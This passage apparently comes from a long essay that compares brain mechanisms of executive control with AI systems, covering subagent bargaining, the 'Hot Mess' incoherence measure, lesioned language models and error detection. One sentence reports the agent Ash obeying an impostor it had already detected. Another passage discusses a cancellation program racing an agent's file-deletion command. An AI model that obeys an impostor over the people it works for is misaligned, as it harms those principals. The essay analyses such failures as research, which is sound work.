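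The *Glossary and Bibliography* in Minsky's book defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. A schema would fit that definition, so Minsky is closer to the second view than people who cite him for "subagents" sometimes assume.

The principle of non-compromise predicts that a deadlock should end because something else takes over. WH's struggle with his left hand does not fit this prediction, since the grip tightened when he pulled. Thrashing fits a little better, since Claude Mythos Preview sometimes gave up and returned an empty result. But a language model working on one problem has no hunger or tiredness to take over, which may be one reason its loops can last so long.

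In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, the psychiatrist Ainslie compares the self to a market, with no faculty in charge. He describes the will as a bargaining situation like the one between nations. People become more consistent, he argues, when they see that their successive choices are related as in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

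An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a man gets 2 units of pleasure from a drink tonight and loses 3 tomorrow, but tonight he counts anything in the future at half its value. Drinking is then worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he drinks, and he will reason the same way every night. Now suppose he believes that tonight's choice will set the pattern for the next six evenings. Drinking on each of those evenings is worth half of 2 − 3, or −0.5, so the total value of drinking tonight is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and he doesn't drink.

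The drawback is that he can't make an exception without threatening the whole arrangement. Ainslie argues that achieving consistency this way has compulsive side effects, and offers this as a rationale for compulsive disorders. That rationale would fit someone who is afraid to skip one check because of what skipping it would mean for all the others. It fits Mr J less well, because he fears a disaster, not a loss of discipline. The calculation also doesn't need separate bargainers, since one man who treats tonight's choice as evidence about his later behaviour will get the same answer.

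### Why subagents should merge

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a system can avoid wasting resources without having a single set of goals. Such a system could be a committee whose members each have a goal and a veto. He withdrew the argument four years later in *Why Not Subagents?*, which he co-wrote.

In the example, two friends, John and David, share one pizza, and each can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is David's favorite and John's least favorite. John would refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David would refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though making both swaps would have pleased them both.

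John and David can do better with a contract. John agrees to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the chances so that anchovy turns up as often as before. Suppose they would have had mushroom 30 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 40 times over 100 evenings. With ten swaps of each kind, the figures become 20, 30 and 50. Both friends gain, and the more such contracts they make, the more they behave like one agent with a complete ranking of toppings. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that subagents with goals have an incentive to become a single agent.

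This lets us test the third view, because a conflict that never settles is evidence that at least one side can't bargain. If WH's left hand wanted table tennis balls in the way David wants anchovy, WH could let it hold a ball all evening in return for leaving his face alone. There is no sign of such a deal in his case, and he kept the arm covered at night.

The test isn't decisive, since real bargainers can fail too. The pizza contract requires both friends to look ahead, expect roughly the same offers and keep their word. Two hemispheres without a corpus callosum might have goals but no good way to negotiate. Conflict between the hands may appear soon after surgery and then fade, although the fibres never grow back. Either a settlement between the hemispheres or ordinary relearning would explain the fading.

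Some conflicts may also leave nothing to trade. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops a formal theory in which agents are probability distributions over outcomes and combine into larger agents. It proves that a combination can leave every member strictly better off when there are three or more possible outcomes, but not when there are only two. The pizza deal depends on a third topping, but a hand holding a ball has only two options, to keep hold of it or let it go.

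### A target without a plan

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit asks when a collection of agents is itself an agent. He has no complete answer, but his working test is whether treating the collection as something with beliefs and goals helps predict what it does. A company passes this test, and so do its employees. He thinks the same frame suits a single human mind, and that some people have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while others have a more cooperative arrangement. Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that would describe a collection and its members in the same terms, much as game theory describes conflict in both war and board games.

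Kulveit's test can be applied to the parts of a system as well as the whole, and a grasping hand does poorly on it. The hand has a target, since it closes around the shape of an object, but planning involves steps that are useful only for what comes after them, such as opening a drawer to get a cup. To predict the delays in SA's right hand, McBride and colleagues needed to know which way a handle pointed. Assuming that the hand wanted the saucepan, which was only a picture on a screen, would not have improved the prediction.

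In the patient with bleeding in his brainstem, the hand rubbed the bedsheet when he wasn't paying attention. The timing could suggest stealth, which would make him a better candidate for having a second agent, but a routine that attention normally suppresses would have the same timing. A fairer test would be to put a barrier between such a hand and an object and see whether the hand ever reaches around it.

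A separated hemisphere is much more like an agent. Joe's right hemisphere may have used his left hand to signal "higher" or "lower" until he guessed the right digit, which would be a step towards a goal and not just a response to a cue. That would show that the hemisphere can pursue a goal, but it would leave open whether there are two minds after callosotomy. In AI, subagents that do work delegated by other agents are usually easy to classify as agents, because someone has given each a task and the means to plan. The memorised 48 in the triangle problem doesn't qualify, because it is a single answer and nothing suggests that the network would look for another way to reach it.

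Ordinary conflicts of value may not involve a second planner either. Planning seems to need much of the brain to work together on one problem, so a person can probably plan only one thing at a time. On this account, goals compete for a single planner rather than each having its own. A woman who puts her alarm clock across the room in the evening is planning against her wish to sleep in, but by morning she is using the same planner to pursue that wish.

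People who favour subagents reply that drives seem to pull at the same moment, as when someone wants to sleep and also wants to put off tomorrow. It does feel that way, but two drives can pull at once without either making plans. The single-planner account fits Mr J, who could be switching between wanting relief and wanting to be free of his rituals. It also fits an agent that inherits drift, because one network produces both the correct statement of the goal and the trades that violate it. It doesn't fit Rhawn Joseph's split-brain patient, whose left hand pointed to the correct material while the right hand tried to force the left towards another.

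### Measuring incoherence

These arguments would be easier to settle if someone could measure how incoherent a system is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to do this for language models. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance is the scatter around that average. Then

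error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

The ratio is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes vary with no consistent pattern. The invented agents below each write a program many times, and two automatic tests check every attempt. The calculation follows Hägele and colleagues' method for software tasks.

| Agent | Passes first test | Passes second test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
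|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always | never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | half the time | half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but only B is unpredictable. Agent C is the most reliable of the three yet has the highest score, because the score is a ratio that describes what kind of errors an agent makes, not how many it makes.

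Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. These 2025 models are now well behind the best. In every setting, errors were more scattered on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had more scattered errors than the shorter half, with almost the same accuracy.

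As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

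Averaging several answers made the errors less scattered, as expected from statistics. If agent B could average five independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.17. But averaging can't help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues take the results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which would show up as bias.

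### What the critics say

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM that appeared soon after the study, argues that the study's abstract overstated the results on model size, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. RobertM also points out that the ratio can be high when both kinds of error are tiny, so a very capable system could score as incoherent and still be dangerous. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

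One of the researchers defended the main finding in the discussion below the post, arguing that if a powerful model's errors are mostly scatter, any wrong goal it pursues is less likely to be the same across copies or over time. But the researchers accepted that the term "coherence" had misled people. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and they revised their blog post to make clear that they had measured only the share of a model's error that comes from scatter.

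Longer reasoning attempts may scatter more because of the questions, whatever the model is like. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that on many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support several. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

The ratio also doesn't distinguish between failures that need different remedies. An agent's answers could scatter because it lost track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, failed to look up a fact that would have changed its mind, or weighed two conflicting principles wrongly. Repeating the instruction just before the agent acts would help with the first failure, and prompting it to ask for information would help with the second.

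### Why scatter is not conflict

Answers can vary without any conflict between goals. A student who guesses on every question has a single goal but doesn't know how to reach it. A commenter on RobertM's post objected that perfect play in games such as rock paper scissors would count as incoherent under the measure, because the best strategy is to choose at random.

Conflict can also occur without scatter. In the toy competition over the cup of tea, the patient whose urge to drink has grown too strong drinks every time, even though the goal of passing the cup is still active and the conflict measure is high. Measured against that goal, his error is all bias, so his error-incoherence is 0. A model that answered 48 on every attempt at the triangle problem, despite internal conflict each time, would also score 0. If the researchers had used the wrong stored answer as their target, the model would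 have made no errors.

Another commenter on the same post describes a person who keeps making a commitment and then abandoning it. Someone who did this every January would be quite predictable, but the person in January and the person in February would be working against each other. Detecting this would require measuring, within a single run, how much of what the system does undoes something else it has done. If one hand fastens ten buttons and the other undoes eight of them, 16 of the 18 movements cancel out. Even this measure would need care, because undoing can be part of a good plan, as in the Tower of Hanoi, where some disks have to move back to pegs they have already left.

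## Which control mechanisms carry over to AI, and which do not

Saying that an AI system has a counterpart of a brain mechanism can mean several things. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves (computational), the procedure it uses (algorithmic), and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure (implementation). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies this scheme to language models and explains it with the example of bird flight, in which the same aerodynamics constrains every bird but some species flap and others soar.

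Two systems can therefore match at one level and differ at another. A person and a language model may both name the ink colour of a word while ignoring its meaning, but do so in quite different ways. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) further divides the implementation level into a system's causal structure, the functions it serves in a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. A computer could copy the causal structure of a brain circuit without having a body for the circuit to serve.

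Similar failures are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many different faults can lead to the same mistake. Ablation, which disables part of a network, is a stricter test. If that part corresponds to a region of the brain, disabling it should produce the same dissociation as damage to that region, impairing the abilities that patients lose and sparing the ones they keep. The result is more convincing if researchers predict the pattern in advance.

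A clear dissociation can appear even when damage does the same harm everywhere. Suppose some damage makes a previously perfect model go wrong on 2 per cent of steps. It will still get 98 per cent of one-step questions right, but only 45 per cent of problems that need 40 correct steps (0.98⁴⁰). The damage would seem to have removed reasoning and spared memory. Finding other damage with the opposite effect would rule out this explanation, but it would not prove that the network has separate modules. As Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage can produce crossed deficits in an artificial network without separate modules.

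### Damaged models and stroke patients

Researchers have applied the ablation test mostly to language, because clinics have detailed records of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The most careful attempt, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), draws on a standard theory that a person naming a picture first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, also selects words but has no stage that assembles sounds. Damaging the model should therefore reproduce patients' errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not their errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

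The researchers added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million of its attempts to name pictures from a clinical test. For each type of response, they then checked whether the pictures that produced it in the model also tended to produce it in 88 patients.

| Response | Correlation between model and patients | Did the researchers expect a match? |
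|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | yes |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 | yes |
| No response | 0.42 | unsure |
| Word related in both meaning and sound | 0.41 | yes |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | 0.35 | unsure |
| Word related in meaning | 0.32 | yes |
| Word related in sound | 0.11 | no |
| Nonword unlike the target | 0.08 | no |

The bottom two correlations are too small to distinguish from zero, as predicted. That prediction was less risky than it looks, because *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) had already reported that sound errors were much rarer in a damaged model than in the patients who mostly make them. The good match for nonwords that sound like the target is also hard for the theory to explain. Still, the researchers predicted a pattern of successes and failures from the model's design and largely found it. They did not show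 that any layer of the model corresponds to a region of the brain.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried to link damage in a language model to damage in the human brain. They trained a statistical model to predict the site of a patient's stroke from the patient's errors, then gave it the errors of a damaged language model. In 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted site was more similar to the damage in the five patients whose errors best matched the language model's than to the damage in randomly chosen patients. But the statistical model had been trained on those same patients, so almost any human-like mixture of errors, even an invented one, would probably pass this test. The result is therefore weak evidence about the inside of the language model.

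Roll and colleagues were more sceptical. They set weights to zero in five small language models, then scored 112,426 outputs and 6,000 samples of human speech for the same symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but in different proportions. Repetition loops occurred in 43 per cent of the models' outputs and 11 per cent of the human samples, while trouble finding words occurred in 0.3 per cent of the outputs and 22 per cent of the human samples. In a smaller set of texts scored by clinicians, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Some of the looping may come from the method, because the models always had to choose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition.

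Researchers who look for resemblances between AI models and human disorders will often find them. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled specialised subnetworks of a model and produced speech like that of two types of aphasia. They had picked the subnetworks by testing which ones harmed grammar and which harmed meaning, so the two kinds of damage were likely to have different effects. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another, whose removal would make a model talk as a patient might. The search aimed for either Broca's aphasia, with halting speech and broken grammar, or Wernicke's, with fluent speech that makes little sense. It succeeded in 32 of 44 attempts when the model was asked to tell a story or explain how to make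 a sandwich. On other prompts, however, only one of the damaged models' 184 answers showed the intended type, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia still has it when the story changes.

### Models that act the patient

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, studied executive control without damaging the models. They used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, works out the current rule from feedback, and has to switch when the rule changes without warning. Three models took the test normally and then while playing the role of someone with one of three frontal impairments. The score is the number of times a participant sorted ten cards in a row correctly, and healthy people averaged 4.7.

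| Role | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Poor at maintaining goals | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Poor at inhibition | 1.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Poor at updating | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The performances may reflect stereotypes of patients, as Hao and colleagues concede. This seems a better explanation than their suggestion that the models may have a brain-like architecture for switching rules, because only the text the models were reading had changed, and imitating an impairment convincingly doesn't require having one. The pattern also differed between models. Gemini and Claude did worst when playing someone with poor inhibition, while GPT-4o did worst when playing someone who loses track of goals.

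### Eight mechanisms in order

No one has applied the ablation test to all the mechanisms of executive control, so any ranking involves judgement. The evidence supports a slightly different order from the one that the look of the failures might suggest, where maintained goals, conflict monitoring and links between modules carry over best.

| Mechanism | Nearest thing in AI | Matching dissociation? | Verdict |
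|---|---|---|---|
| A maintained goal that biases processing | instructions in the context | partly, in one vision-language model | good |
| Links between modules | messages between agents | likely, but no formal test | good between agents, unclear within a network |
| Comparing intended and actual output | a check on the finished answer | partly | fair |
| Arbitration between habit and planning | answering at once or reasoning first | only in a purpose-built agent | partial |
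| Conflict monitoring | features that are more active after a clash | no | partial |
| Automatic inhibition | no clear candidate | no test | unproven |
| Chemical signals that set value | reward during training | no | poor in a finished model |
| Fast stopping | software that halts an agent | no | poor within a model |

### Keeping a goal in force

The instruction in a language model's context is the nearest thing it has to the goal that prefrontal neurons maintain. In both cases, a familiar response can override the goal. In Hou and colleagues' Stroop task, when a word and its colour label clashed, the models answered with the word 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Most of the models' errors were therefore familiar responses rather than random guesses, as we would expect if the goal were weak.

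The goal's influence also varies in degree. In Wang's experiments with redefined words, the familiar meaning typically cut the right answer's advantage by a factor of about 23 when the new meaning was presented as the rule of a game, but by about 6 when it came from a technical document. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can hold the right information while giving the wrong answer. In a task with competing variables, a simple classifier could read the correct value from the final layer in 74 per cent of the cases where the model had written a wrong one. This resembles goal neglect, although a classifier may be able to read information that the model cannot use.

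*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) reports the closest thing to a matching dissociation. A small model had to name the ink colours of two coloured words in one image. Hu then switched off a group of features in two of the model's later layers.

| First word | Second word | Errors on second word before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches its ink | clashes with its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
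| clashes with its ink | clashes with its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The ablation barely changed the model's errors when the second word matched its ink color. Losing the goal would have this effect, since reading a matching word gives the right answer. General damage that shows up first on harder trials would produce the same pattern. The model also sometimes repeated the word "ink" after the ablation, which doesn't look like a lost goal.

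The function of maintaining a goal carries over well to AI, but the procedure does so only partly. The main difference is how the goal persists. Neurons have to keep a goal active from moment to moment, and it disappears when they stop. An instruction stays in a model's context until software removes it, so a model usually fails because something else outweighs the goal. A reminder may help both, but in a patient it revives activity that has faded, whereas in a model it adds a second, more recent copy of the instruction.

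### Connecting the parts

*Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (Dean, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes how bundles of nerve fibres speed signals between distant regions of the brain, often in both directions. Agents with separate contexts can fail as split-brain patients do, because one part lacks information that another has. For this reason, the agent Ash obeyed an impostor it had already detected in another channel.

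Researchers could test this comparison more cleanly in AI agents than in patients. They could divide a set of facts between two agents, block messages between them, and use the disconnection score that Bekir and colleagues used for touch. If the agents answered 95 per cent of the questions that needed only one agent's facts and 20 per cent of those that needed facts from both, the score would be 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

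That result is unsurprising, since any system fails without information it needs. The analogy is strong here partly because it requires so little similarity between the two systems. It also has limits, because an agent passes on only what it writes down, while callosal fibres carry activity that has not been put into words.

The comparison with the brain is harder to make inside a single language model. Each layer typically adds its results to one shared set of numbers that all later layers can read, so an experimenter has no narrow bundle of connections to cut.

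### Noticing conflict

In the Stroop task, people usually do better on a word that clashes with its ink colour if the previous word also clashed. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and Botvinick and colleagues propose that it happens because the first clash increases control. Hu found the same pattern in 12 of 13 vision-language models, which gave the second word's correct colour a higher probability when the first word had clashed. The other model already named every colour correctly.

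A simpler explanation, which Hu partly concedes, is that a first word that clashes with its ink gives the model a clearer example of the task. If the word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading the word and naming the ink, but if it is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only naming the ink. The model could therefore do better on the second word without monitoring anything. Researchers could test this by showing an unambiguous worked example before every image. If an earlier clash then no longer helped, there would be little reason to suppose that the model has a monitor.

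The ablation result also fits poorly with the idea that these features are a conflict monitor. Hu chose them because they were more active after a clash. If they signaled a need for more control, removing them should have eliminated the benefit of an earlier clash. But after they were removed, errors were still nearly three times as common when the first word had matched its ink than when it had clashed. The features look more like part of the control itself. Conflict monitoring therefore ranks below maintained goals, even though the original theory gives an exact formula that researchers could apply to a network.

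### Checking the answer

A system can't detect its own mistakes if it judges an answer only by how strongly it favoured that answer when choosing it, because it always chooses the answer it favours most. It needs a second evaluation that is at least partly independent of the first. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such an evaluation in Gemma 3 27B. They had the model answer general-knowledge questions, then showed it its own answers and asked whether each was correct.

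Out of every 1,000 questions, the model got about 755 right and 245 wrong. It accepted about 740 of its right answers, but also about 167 of its wrong ones. When it flagged a wrong answer, it changed the answer 97 per cent of the time, but most of the new answers were also wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues found a signal in the model's activity at the line break just after the answer. Given one wrong answer that the model would flag and one that it would accept, a classifier using this activity told them apart 96 per cent of the time. The best combination of the model's stated confidence and other outward measures reached 72 per cent. The signal also affected error detection. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer and then restored the activity at the line break, the model could detect errors again.

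In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, altering a model's earlier activity also changed its judgment of its own output. Together, these results provide better causal evidence for output checking than there is for conflict monitoring, so output checking should rank higher. It is less clear whether an engineer would gain much by reading the signal. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding internal activity to a detector that already used the model's outputs improved it by only 0.2 to 6 percentage points. However, its detectors predicted whether an answer was wrong, not whether the model would admit the error.

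The resemblance to the comparator model of movement is loose. In that model, the brain checks a movement as it happens, but Kumaran and colleagues' signal evaluates an answer that is already complete. Asvin G. and Lindsey's results also suggest that a model compares its words with its intention only when a question about them comes up, whereas a person who had to be asked before noticing that they had grasped the wrong cup would have a serious disorder.

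### Habit, planning and the choice between them

Language models have something like a habitual response. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. Written reasoning can override such habits. On the text version of the card-sorting test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.5 completed runs when it had to answer at once and 5.0 when it reasoned first.

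In the card-sorting study, the experimenters decided when the model would reason, but arbitration requires the system to decide for itself when extra effort is worthwhile. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that people take longer on trials with more conflict and, according to its title, more computation helps models too. But a model that benefits from more computation may still be unable to judge when to use it. The evidence on tools was discouraging, since Gemini 3 ran code about as often on easy maths problems as on hard ones.

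Damage to different parts of a rat's striatum can leave its behaviour either habitual or goal-directed. The dual-process network matched half of this pattern, because it fell back on its default when researchers switched off its control network, but they had built it with separate default and control parts. In an ordinary language model, the same network produces both the quick answer and the reasoning, and no one seems to have found one kind of damage that removes only the quick answer and another that removes only the reasoning.

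### Suppressing a response and stopping an action

The gate features in Gemma may be a counterpart to the automatic inhibition in SA's healthy hand. They favour the answer "no" by default, much as the basal ganglia are thought to hold back all actions. But the gates hold back a report until there is evidence for it, whereas the inhibition in SA's hand cancelled a response that had already started.

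A fairer test would treat a network's layers as a stand-in for time. Researchers could give a model an irrelevant cue and follow the answer it triggers from layer to layer. If the model has automatic inhibition, support for that answer should rise and then fall below its level without the cue. Removing the component responsible for inhibition should eliminate the fall but leave the rise, as in SA's alien hand. Wang's results suggest that any such inhibition is incomplete, because familiar meanings still weakened the correct answer at the output of all 11 models. Until someone runs this test, the mechanism is neither proven nor ruled out in AI.

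Fast stopping carries over less well. In the stop-signal race, a second process has to overtake an action that is already under way. A language model finishes computing one piece of text before it takes in anything new, so a stop signal can't arrive partway through that computation. The word "stop" in its context is another instruction, and following it doesn't require an especially fast process.

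Engineers can build a race outside the model. Suppose an agent's command to delete some files waits four seconds before it runs, and a separate program needs three seconds to read the command and cancel it. The files survive if the program starts immediately, but not if it starts two seconds late. As in the human task, the outcome depends on the two speeds and the delay, but here the engineers, not the network, set all three. A model that controls a robot would be a better place to look for a real counterpart, because the robot's arm keeps moving while the model generates its next piece of text.

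### Signals that set value

Dean and colleagues distinguish point-to-point connections in the brain from signals, some of them chemical, that the brain broadcasts widely. Dopamine is mostly a broadcast signal.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, describe what they call value neurons and dopamine neurons in several open models. The activity of the value neurons predicts the chance that the model will eventually reach a correct answer. The dopamine neurons track sudden changes in that chance. Leaving out a discount for future rewards, the quantity is

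prediction error = chance of success after a step − chance of success before it.

A step that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.9 therefore gives an error of +0.5. Neuroscientists use the same form of calculation to describe dopamine cells.

One model scored 75 per cent on a maths test. Silencing the top 1 per cent of its value neurons in a single layer lowered the score to 20 per cent, averaged over the four layers tried, while silencing random neurons made almost no difference. In the one layer where the researchers also tested factual recall, recall scores changed by less than four points in either direction. The researchers take these results as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specific to reward, but warn that they may have just picked neurons with unusually large activity. Small errors that build up over many steps could also explain the difference between maths and recall.

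Xu and colleagues found that a model lost much of its ability to do maths, which is also the wrong deficit by the ablation standard. Patients who start gambling while taking a dopamine agonist keep their abilities but change what they want. A matching result would be a model that began to prefer risky bets when researchers boosted its dopamine neurons, while its arithmetic stayed the same.

Reward during training is a better counterpart to dopamine because it changes what the model tends to do, as the penalty for tool calls did. But this teaching signal stops when training ends. A trained model has nothing that clearly plays dopamine's other role of changing how attractive an option seems from moment to moment.

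### Is the comparison too strict, or too generous?

One could object that the ablation standard misses a deeper similarity, because brains and AI systems face some of the same problems. Ku and colleagues explain that handling several things in parallel is efficient but causes interference when they share features. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) presents a model in which interference follows from making reading and perception efficient. If that is right, any system that reads fluently will sometimes read a word when it should name the word's colour, whatever the system is made of.

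The argument from shared problems works well for goals and interference, and may explain why maintaining a goal carries over so well to AI. It also implies that control mechanisms should differ where the problems differ. The brain needs fast stopping because an arm keeps moving after a plan has changed, but a system writing text does not have this problem. Even systems that share a problem can solve it in different ways, as some birds stay in the air by flapping and others by soaring.

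The opposite objection is that clinical language makes the comparison look stronger than it is. Language models learned from human writing, which includes descriptions of patients and jokes about fingers that move on their own. Roll and colleagues warn that clinical names encourage people to diagnose models or treat them as human. This objection greatly weakens the evidence from card-sorting performances and from anything a model writes about its own lapses.

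This objection counts less against ablation. Yang and colleagues did not tell LLaVA to behave like a stroke patient, and they compared which pictures it failed on, not how it described its trouble. But the model had still learned from people which words are common. "Stethoscope" and "microscope", both fairly rare words, were among the hardest names for both the patients and the damaged model. Rare words may be easily lost after damage in any system that learns from human language. Yang and colleagues' data could help to settle this. If the patients and the model still failed on the same pictures when all the names were equally common, word frequency could not explain the overlap.
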